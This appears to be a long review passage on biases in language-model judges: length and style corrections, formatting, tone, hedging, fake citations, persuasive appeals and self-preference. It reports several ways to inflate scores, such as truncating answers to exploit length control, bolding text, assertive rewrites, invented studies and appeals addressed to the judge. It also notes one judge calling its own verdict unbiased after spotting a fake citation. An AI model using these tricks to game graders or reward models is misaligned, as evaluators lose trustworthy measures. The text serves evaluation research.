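Here σ is the same function as in the preference profiles, which turns any number into a probability. The model term is the general advantage of candidate *m* over baseline *b*. The question term accounts for some questions being harder for the baseline than others, and γ is the difficulty of question *x*. In the length term, *sd* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is the weight the judge gives to length when comparing these two models. The tanh function makes extra length matter less and less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, and an answer two standard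 deviations longer gets only 0.96.

The regression first estimates each question's difficulty from all the models on the leaderboard. It then fits the other weights separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

The second step sets the length difference to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the length term disappears, and the corrected win rate is the average of what remains:

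$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a candidate's model term is -0.4, φ is 1, the question term is zero, and the candidate's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The judge prefers the candidate with probability σ(-0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Correcting for length sets the length difference to zero, which lowers the probability to σ(-0.4), or 40%, so the candidate now loses to the baseline. The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate, because the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%.

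In the verbosity experiment, length control narrows GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. The results for the other models are more mixed. This table gives the percentage-point change in win rate from plain to verbose answers.

| Model | Raw gain | Gain with length control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 7.4 | 3.6 |
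| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.3 | -0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Length control cuts the average gain by about two thirds, from 6.8 points to 2.2. Claude 2.1 keeps more than half of its gain, partly because length control raises the weaker models' scores into a range where the same improvement adds more percentage points. The remaining gain may also reflect bias that the correction missed, or the real value of a more detailed answer.

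Some evidence suggests that correcting for length moves scores towards human preference as well as making them steadier. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters also favor longer answers, so if AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had given length the same weight as they did, removing the effect of length should have lowered the correlation. The rise suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the voters did. The evidence isn't strong, since Dubois and colleagues put the chance of seeing such a difference by luck at 7%.

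Length control also creates a new way to cheat. Someone can cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers lose, but the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate if the answers had been longer. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. Their remedy is a small penalty on the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only to explain what is left. This reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%, still 8.5 points above the raw win rate. Under another correction, which averages separately over questions where the candidate wrote more and questions where it wrote less, the same trick added 40.8 points.

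### Style control in a Bradley-Terry model

Chatbot Arena has no fixed baseline, so it needs a different regression. It ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength β and assumes that A beats B with probability σ(β_A - β_B). Fitting the strengths means finding the values that best predict who won each vote. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group that ran the site added style to the same equation:

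$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalize}\Big(\frac{a_k-b_k}{a_k+b_k}\Big)$$

The four style features are length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, *a* and *b* are the amounts in the two answers, and dividing their difference by their sum makes it proportional. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives a difference of about 0.02 before normalization for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

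The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together. It can separate them because the same model sometimes writes more than its opponent and sometimes less. The site then ranks the models by β alone, as if every pair of answers had the same style. Length control gives each model its own φ, but this regression uses one set of style weights for all models, so it assumes that a long answer gets the same bonus whichever model wrote it.

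LMSYS's regression on human votes shows that people reward length too. Length had a weight of 0.249. If one unit is a standard deviation, a length advantage of that size raises the chance of winning an even contest to 56%. Lists, headers and bold had weights of only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, these three weights rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, because formatted answers tend to be longer and the regression then attributed some of length's effect to formatting. Adjusting for length and formatting moved some models considerably, with Grok-2-mini falling from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rising from 16th to 10th.

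Li and colleagues applied the same correction to Arena-Hard, where a judge casts the votes, and measured markdown density. With the correction (last column of the Arena-Hard table), Llama's detailed answers drop from 53.5 to 39.8, which turns a 9-point lead over its plain answers into a deficit of about 2. The plain answers now score highest for all three models. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled score by manipulating length or markdown. Their results support this for the four instructions they tried, but some models trained against a judge keep high scores under style control.

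The correction may subtract too much. If it removed only the bonus for style, answers with the same content should score the same, but after correction detailed answers score 2 to 4 points below plain ones, and heavily formatted answers 5 to 7 points below. Either the instructions made the answers worse in ways the raw score didn't reflect, or the regression overcorrects. Human votes on these answers would settle the question, but the experiment didn't include any.

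Li and colleagues compared how the judge and human voters ranked whole models. When they applied style control to both the judge's verdicts and the human votes, the rank correlation between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena was 0.986, compared with 0.949 when they corrected only the human votes, so the judge and the voters ranked the models similarly once style was controlled for. However, those models were answering in their usual style, not a style chosen to raise the judge's scores.

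### What the corrections leave in and what they take out

A regression can only correct for a property that someone has measured. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated how far judges favor their own answers and those of related models, and adding a term for length left the estimates virtually unchanged. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes another preference that a length correction can miss. Judges comparing answers about images prefer the answer that seems more informative, even when the image shows it to be wrong. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of comparisons, the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When it was wrong in 50%, they did only slightly better than guessing. Length and informativeness usually go together, but one answer can make more claims than another of the same length.

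Developers have responded by correcting for more features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and sentiment to Chatbot Arena's controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also corrects for how long an answer takes to load.

Answers of unusual length cause a different problem. To predict the win rate at equal length, the regression needs some answers near equal length, a requirement statisticians call positivity. If a model pads every answer to between one and two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh value lies between 0.76 and 0.96 for every question, never near zero. If that model wins 60% of the time, a model term of 0.41 with no length effect fits the verdicts about as well as a model term of -0.45 with a φ of 1. Yet the corrected win rate is 60% in the first case and 39% in the second. The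 penalty on φ pushes the fit toward the first, so a model that pads every answer might keep more of its gain than one that pads only some. This risk is theoretical, as the penalty is weak and Dubois and colleagues saw no effect from it on ordinary models.

*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapted length control by sorting the length differences into bins and smoothing over them, because it is hard to justify any particular curve in advance. This relaxes the assumption about the curve's shape, but a bin with no answers still provides no evidence. Style control handles this problem better because it estimates one length weight for all models, so data from other models help correct the score of a model that is always verbose.

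The most serious objection to the corrections is that they remove too much. Both methods remove the entire length effect, but an evaluator who wants to match human preference should remove only the part that people don't share. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests models that converse in speech, people favored the longer response by 12.9% and judges by 17.3%. By those figures, people shared about three quarters of the judges' preference for length.

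In the earlier example, the judge preferred the long-winded candidate 59% of the time, and length control reduced that to 40%. If people also like longer answers, but with a φ of 0.6 instead of 1, they would prefer the candidate with probability σ(-0.4 + 0.6 × 0.76), or 51%. As an estimate of human preference, the raw score would then be 8 points too high and the corrected score 11 points too low.

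LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and that length may go along with quality. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is both longer and better, but the regression attributes its win to length. LMSYS proposed randomized trials to isolate the effects of length and markdown.

Adjusting for a difference in length also doesn't correct for a judge being less accurate on long answers in general. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted answers by length and measured the accuracy of four recent judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Accuracy generally fell as answers got longer in three of the six datasets, but did not decline consistently in the other three. Neither method would adjust the verdict on two long answers of equal length, even though that verdict may be less reliable than one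 on two short answers.

Researchers continue to use length control despite these faults. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. Reporting both is sensible, since readers can at least infer from a large gap that length strongly affected the result.

### Bold, lists, links and emojis

Arena-Hard's instructions changed several things at once. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, isolated single features. They collected chatbot answers that contained a given feature, removed it and left everything else alone, which gave 200 pairs per feature. An indifferent judge would give the version with the feature a win rate of 50%. GPT-4 Turbo's figures were:

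| Feature | Win rate of the version with the feature (%) |
|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5 |
| An affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 88.75 |
| Links | 87.25 |
| Emojis | 86.75 |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5 |
| Lists | 75.75 |

The sampling error is at most about 3.5 points, so all six preferences are real. The answers being compared had the same content, so a judge that assessed only content should have called a tie. Formatting can also outweigh a real difference in quality, although these results don't show how often. In one of the paper's examples, two answers correctly calculate the shadow of a 60-metre building. GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous answer until the researchers put parts of the weaker one in bold.

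People didn't judge those pairs, so Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people by counting formatting in existing collections of votes. In AlpacaEval's data, 42.8% of the answers that GPT-4 preferred contained bold text, compared with 16.8% of those it rejected. In Chatbot Arena's human votes, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both GPT-4 and people favor bold text and lists, but GPT-4 does so more strongly.

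The counts are only weak evidence for this. Most models on AlpacaEval lose to GPT-4 Turbo, so the preferred answers there are mostly its own and have its usual formatting. Zhang and colleagues' data also show that people slightly favored answers with emojis and links, although the paper says people don't share GPT-4's preference for them. Emojis appeared in 0.73% of the answers that people preferred and 0.62% of those they rejected, and links appeared in 1.20% and 1.08%, respectively.

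Very little training data is enough to produce a preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one an evaluator would prefer. They removed every answer with the relevant formatting from a large set of pairs, and a reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time, which is close to chance. They then added pairs in which the formatted answer was always the preferred one. When these made up 0.14% of the data, the model chose lists 71.5% of the time, and at 0.7% it chose them 77.5% of the time. For bold text, 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. The original set had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 examples. A company that collects preferences from human raters could easily include that many by accident.

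When Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot against such a reward model, every method they tried made the chatbot use more bold text and lists. The increase was greater when the chatbot kept generating new answers for the reward model to score during training. Even the reward model trained on unformatted answers led the chatbot to use more formatting.

Deleting the offending data meant discarding 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one that captures the effect of formatting. During training, a penalty keeps the quality score from rising and falling with the number of bold words or list items. This reduced the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy on a standard test. However, the method requires retraining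 the evaluator, and most benchmarks use an unmodified commercial model.

### Newer judges and fixes that need no retraining

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) compared nine ways of running five judges, all queried in 2025. To measure style bias, Soumik had a model write 50 answers twice, once in markdown and once in plain prose, and showed each judge both versions in both orders. The bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 is neutral and 1 means the judge always chose markdown.

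A similar score measures length bias on 50 pairs in which one version expands the other without adding facts. Another 25 pairs match a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one really is better. The last two columns show agreement with the human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Chose the complete answer (%) | Agreement with people, simple prompt (%) | Agreement with people, combined method (%) |
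|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 100 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 100 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | -0.12 | 100 | 58.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 88 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | -0.04 | 96 | 65.0 | 65.7 |

Style bias was larger than length bias for every judge except Llama, for which the two were about equal. Style bias also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time for mathematics, but in creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may improve a technical answer.

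Soumik and one volunteer therefore judged 30 of the pairs, and between them chose markdown 57% of the time. Because people and judges saw the same answers, which is rare, we can calculate the unmatched gain. The baseline is 50%, the score of prose against itself. Switching to markdown raises the win rate to 57% with people and 97% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, an unmatched gain of 40 points. By the same calculation, counting ties as half a win, the gain is 33 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28 for Llama, 27 for Claude and zero for GPT-4o.

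The human standard is weak because it comes from only two people, one of them the study's author, who agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Even so, Soumik calculates that the human figure is unlikely to be above 70%, which would be 27 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A real benchmark would show a smaller effect, because both models being compared usually format their answers.

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer version. With 50 pairs, the preferences measured for Claude and GPT-4o can't be distinguished from zero, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash barely can. When the shorter answer had lost real content, nearly all the judges recognized the complete one, so their choices also depended on content. A correction that assumes every judge has the same preference for length would be wrong for some of them.

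The fix that most improved overall agreement with people was a combined method in which the judge scores five criteria and reasons step by step, with the answers in both orders. It raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama, and made no clear difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it did little to reduce the biases. Style bias went from 0.68 to 0.73 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length bias rose for four of the five judges, including GPT-4o, where it went from -0.04 to 0.28.

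Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced style bias more, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Judging in both orders and calling conflicts a tie lowered accuracy on that test, by 11 points for GPT-4o, because it discarded correct verdicts. No method reduced length bias for all the judges.

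Scoring each quality separately is another option. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating each quality separately made language-model judges notably better at assessing factual accuracy, but it did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments. For comparing models, Soumik recommends putting all the answers into the same format before the judge sees them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, though neither was among the nine methods in the study. Converting everything to plain text would remove the reward for bold type and bullets, but it would also remove the table from an answer that needed one.

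## Does a confident or warm tone sway judges more than people?

Converting an answer to plain text would not change its tone. A writer can still make the answer more assertive, remove its hedges, add signs of authority such as citations, or make it warmer. Each change can affect a judge's verdict, though not always in the answer's favor. Whether judges react more strongly than people is mostly unknown, because researchers have rarely shown both the same answers. Where they have tested hedges and short statements of confidence on both, the hedges moved most judges but hardly moved people. Fake references swayed both. No such comparison exists for a generally assertive voice or for warmth.

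### Assertive answers, in pairs and on a scale

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether a judge's reaction to tone depends on the scoring format. They recorded which of two answers to each MT-Bench question a judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of three ways. The assertive version had to sound expert and leave no room for doubt, the elaborate version used dense technical language, and the polite version was courteous, accommodating and encouraging. They instructed o3-mini not to change any facts or figures and to keep existing errors.

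The researchers counted a flip when the judge switched to preferring the rewritten answer. Each judge evaluated the answers in two ways, by choosing between them and by rating each one separately from 1 to 7. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped.

| Judge | Assertive, pairs | Assertive, ratings | Elaborate, pairs | Elaborate, ratings | Polite, pairs | Polite, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
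| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.3 | 9.5 | 31.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5 | 7.0 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 32.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.0 | 11.0 | 35.5 | 9.0 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 25.5 | 8.5 | 35.2 | 8.0 | 36.0 | 10.2 |

On average, about 35% of verdicts flipped when judges chose between answers and 9% when they rated them. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

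Another experiment in the paper suggests why the formats differ. Tripathi and colleagues selected and simplified 400 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark with checkable formatting rules such as using exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to assess only whether an answer followed the rules. When both answers followed every rule, the correct verdict was a tie. Judges choosing between the answers called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, whereas judges rating the answers gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time. A judge that rarely calls a tie has to pick a winner based on some other difference, and tone may be the only one available.

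When an assertive answer broke one or two of the three rules, judges choosing between answers became much worse at picking the plain answer that followed them all. Judges rating answers could still tell the difference, about as accurately as before.

Tone could also change a ranking. The researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked MT-Bench models more assertive. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between answers, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B all rose considerably. The ranking based on ratings changed less, but it had started with GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, in its bottom three, so its stability is a weak reason to prefer it.

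The 35% figure probably overstates the effect of tone. Three very different rewrites flipped almost the same share of verdicts (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), which suggests that something they had in common caused some of the flips. o3-mini is a much better writer than most of the models whose answers it rewrote, and it may have improved their prose whatever the tone. The experiment didn't include a neutral paraphrase to measure that effect, and people didn't vote on the rewritten answers.

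More recent judges can resist an assertive tone when the question has a clear answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 factual questions, pairing a hesitant correct answer with an incorrect one that used assertive phrases such as "It is definitively established that". Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. As in Tripathi and colleagues' results, tone matters most when the judge has little else to separate the answers, which is the case in many benchmark comparisons between good models.

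### People miss errors in assertive answers

An assertive tone also misleads people. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five chatbots write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the chatbots to sound authoritative and persuasive in some answers and cautious and unsure in others, while the rest had no tone instruction. Crowdworkers, who were allowed to look things up, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers checked about 60 answers per tone more carefully. The table leaves out answers where the chatbot refused the request.

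| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers (%) | According to the authors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the answers where the authors found the most. The authors' samples are too small to show that assertive answers contain more errors than cautious ones, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to chance.

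Assertiveness also correlated with people's overall quality scores, at 0.68, and the cautious answers scored worst. This comparison isolates tone less well than Tripathi and colleagues' does, because the instructions also changed the content. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. People penalized refusals more heavily than any other fault.

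If an assertive tone fools judges and people equally, it raises judges' scores no more than people's, even though the answers are no more accurate. Hosking and colleagues didn't test any judges, so it isn't known whether an assertive tone would raise judges' scores more than people's, less, or by the same amount.

### Hedges and statements of confidence

The most direct comparison between judges and people comes from EMBER, a benchmark that Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* It includes 2,000 answers to factual questions, and people had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o produced two more versions of each answer, one with a phrase expressing confidence and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure". The phrases came from the 20 expressions of confidence and the 20 hedges that chatbots use most often. Human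 annotators checked that the wording was natural.

The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the answer to be marked, and labels that answer correct or incorrect. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each judge accepted, for the half of the data that GPT-4 wrote.

| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
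| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Adding statements of confidence didn't help. Most judges slightly preferred the plain answer, perhaps because some of the insertions were clumsy. One answer, for example, states that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". Hedges hurt far more, lowering GPT-4o's verdicts by 19 points and Llama 3 8B's by 47, though GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. A chatbot that hedges a lot could therefore raise its score with several of these judges by dropping the hedges.

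Lee and colleagues then gave 100 of the questions to nine people, with three marking each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on confident ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. Over all 2,000 answers, correct and incorrect, GPT-4o's accuracy works out at 89.6% for plain answers, 89.2% for confident ones and 79.7% for hedged ones. Hedging therefore lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points and people's by 0.3. With only 100 questions, the true drop for people could be several points, but it is probably smaller than GPT-4o's.

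This compares how well judges and people mark correctness, not which answers they would prefer. The annotators had the correct answer in front of them, so they didn't need to use tone as a clue. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had to find the facts for themselves, and tone misled them. Without a reference answer, people might well penalize hedges too, since people in Li and colleagues' preference profiles voted against answers that admitted limits.

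EMBER also has 823 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other isn't. Llama 3 70B picked the correct answer 88.5% of the time when both were plain, and 72.0% when only the correct one was hedged. The effect was larger in a separate comparison where both answers could be right. The same judge preferred GPT-4o's plain answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

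A 36-point fall is enough to reverse any ranking of the two models, and the chatbot loses those points for admitting doubt. But some of the penalty may be fair, since an unnecessary "I'm not sure" makes a correct answer less useful. Nobody collected human votes on these pairs to compare with the judge's verdicts.

The judges in EMBER are now old. Yin and colleagues' test, which combined hedged correct answers with assertive incorrect ones, is the closest to a replication with newer judges. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 1% error rate on that test, which suggests that the strongest judges largely no longer have this weakness on factual questions. There is no comparable evidence for essays or advice.

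### Citations and claims of expertise

Fake scholarly support misled the same judges much more than assertive wording did. In another of Yin and colleagues' tests, only the incorrect answers cited made-up studies and institutions and used academic jargon. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 51.0%, which is no better than guessing. Both tests drew their questions from the same collection, so question difficulty can't explain much of the drop from the confidence test.

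Warning the judge about fake authority before it chose raised accuracy to 90.6% for Claude, 82.8% for gpt-oss and 74.8% for Gemma. Asking Claude to review its verdict afterwards raised its accuracy less, to 84.4%. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labeled its verdict unbiased.

Other judges have done the opposite and penalized fake citations. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, appended an invented book, web address or quotation to one of two answers. They tested seven language-model judges, five of them from 2026, and eight decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. A typical decision model picked the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation. That rose to 81% when the worse answer had one and fell to 41%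 when the better answer did. The 2026 language-model judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were also biased when the citation was on the better answer.

The difference may lie in how convincing the fake sources are. Yin and colleagues worked theirs into the answer, while Lukassen and colleagues added theirs at the end, including some that were absurd. In one quotation, Nelson Mandela reflects in 1994 on a bird leaving its nest. A human reader would probably also trust that answer less, so the judges' reaction may be sensible.

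Claiming that an expert approves of a solution has a small and unreliable effect on judges' scores. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, added persuasive sentences to incorrect solutions from six mathematics benchmarks and had language models score them from 0 to 5. When the added text claimed that a mathematics expert had validated the solution, scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo rose by 3% to 6%, but scores from GPT-4o fell on five of the six benchmarks.

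The paper tested seven appeals, including flattery, pity and a claim that most people agree. It concludes that all 14 judges are vulnerable, but GPT-4o lowered its score in 28 of 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark. Among the four judges with detailed results, the largest increase from a single appeal was 8%, or about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, which came from telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the solution matched its own past judgments. The researchers compare the strength of the appeals by averaging only the cases in which the score went up, which makes every appeal look more effective than it is.

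Combining appeals inflated scores more than using one alone. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, the strongest pair raised scores by 6% to 11%. Telling this judge to ignore persuasion helped against some appeals but not others, and asking it to reason step by step tended to make the inflation worse. In pairwise choice, the best single appeal raised the win rate from 36% to 42%, but with 100 questions that rise could be chance. Many of the appeals address the judge directly, so they are closer to tampering than to a change of tone.

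A label outside the answer can also sway a judge. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed how often GPT-4o picked the first one by 18 percentage points. Swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7 points. Chatbots normally can't choose how a benchmark labels their answers, so labels are harder to exploit than citations.

Lukassen and colleagues cite *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), which found that fake references swayed human judges as well as language models. Some of the increase they produce in language-model judges' scores would therefore probably appear in people's scores too, so checking the facts would reveal more than a human vote.

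### Warmth and enthusiasm

Tripathi and colleagues came closest to testing warmth with the content held fixed. Their polite rewrite flipped 35% of verdicts when judges chose between answers and 10% when judges rated them. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo favored answers with exclamation marks or a cheerful "Sure" at the start.

Strong emotion seems to have the opposite effect. Lukassen and colleagues also used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone without changing the conclusion. When the better answer had one of these tones, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language-model judges were also biased in this test, at least as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

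These figures combine all four tones, so they don't show how judges react to cheerfulness alone. Both answers in each pair were also correct, and the better one was mainly better because it was clearer, an advantage that an emotional rewrite can easily remove. One angry answer to a question about car prices begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Most people would prefer the other answer, but the study didn't ask people to compare them.

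In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers whose tone varies naturally. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each answer's tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Most of this advantage probably comes from other differences between the answers. In a regression that controlled for model strength, answer length and formatting, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and a neutral one -0.026, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had a weight close to zero. Controlling for length, formatting, tone and emojis together moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down the rankings and Claude 3.7 up.

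Voters therefore seem to like some warmth, and people probably share part of judges' preference for it. The size of that part is unknown because the Arena data are observational and include no judge's verdicts on the same answers. The tone people want also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to visitors who ask the chatbot to insult them.

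## Does writing in the style of the judge's own model family raise the score?

Besides tone, a text has patterns of phrasing and layout that can mark it as the work of a particular model family (one developer's line of related models, such as GPT or Llama). A judge may favor those patterns in its own answers, which is called self-preference, or in answers from other models in its family. It may also favor them in answers from an unrelated model that learned them by training on text from the judge's family, which is called preference leakage. Other developers can gain only this last advantage, because they can't enter a judge such as GPT-4o in a benchmark as their own model but can train a model on its answers.

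Training a model to write in the style of the judge's own model family raises the model's score from that judge, compared with the score an unrelated judge gives the same answers. Putting a few of the judge's answers in the prompt as examples had no such effect in the one experiment that tried it. Human votes on the same answers are scarce, so most of these results compare one judge with another.

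### Is the judge biased, or are its answers better?

A strong judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good. In one experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, the reasoning model QwQ-32B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 93.0% of the time. That looks like extreme vanity, but three outside judges together preferred QwQ's answers 92.4% of the time. (This Chen is not the one who studied sentiment in Chatbot Arena.)

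Chen and colleagues model the chance that a judge picks its own answer as

$$P(\text{own answer preferred}) = \sigma(\delta + b)$$

where δ is how much better its answer really is and *b* is its bias towards itself. A win rate reveals only the sum of the two. To separate them, the researchers estimate δ from a gold judgment, the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is then

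$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B each judged the same answers from both models. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judgment gave them 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is 52.3 - 54.5, or -2.2 points. Llama gave its own answers 50.0%, while the gold judgment gave them 45.5%, so its DBG score is +4.5 points. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would seem to favor its own answers by about two points, because Llama gave those answers a win rate of only 50.0%.

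If every question were alike, we could also recover the biases themselves:

$$\delta = \ln\frac{0.545}{0.455} \approx 0.18, \qquad b_{\text{Qwen}} = \ln\frac{0.523}{0.477} - 0.18 \approx -0.09$$

Llama's quality gap is -0.18 and its observed log-odds are zero, so its bias is +0.18. With a sample of 500 questions, Qwen's small negative score could easily be chance, so we can safely conclude only that Qwen's apparent self-preference disappears.

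The gold standard is itself a panel of language-model judges. Chen and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 100 questions. The two agreed on 74% of the verdicts and gave the better model win rates of 66% and 63%. That check used a 70-billion-parameter Llama and an 8-billion-parameter one, a pair that is easier to judge than most.

A judge can also get a high DBG score because it is incompetent rather than biased. A judge that flipped a coin would give its own answers a win rate of 50%. If those answers had a win rate of 8% under the gold judgment, the DBG score would be 42 points without any favoritism. Chen and colleagues report a score of 41.7 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the smallest in the family, and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, both compared with Llama 70B. They conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but the smallest model may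 just be unable to tell which answer is better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, first tested whether each of 20 models, acting as a judge, could pick the better of two clearly unequal answers. Thirteen did so at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. To measure self-preference, they counted how often a judge chose its own answer over an equally good one in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when neither was its own.

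LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of the equal pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. By this measure, eight of the 20 models significantly favored their own answers and nine significantly disfavored them.

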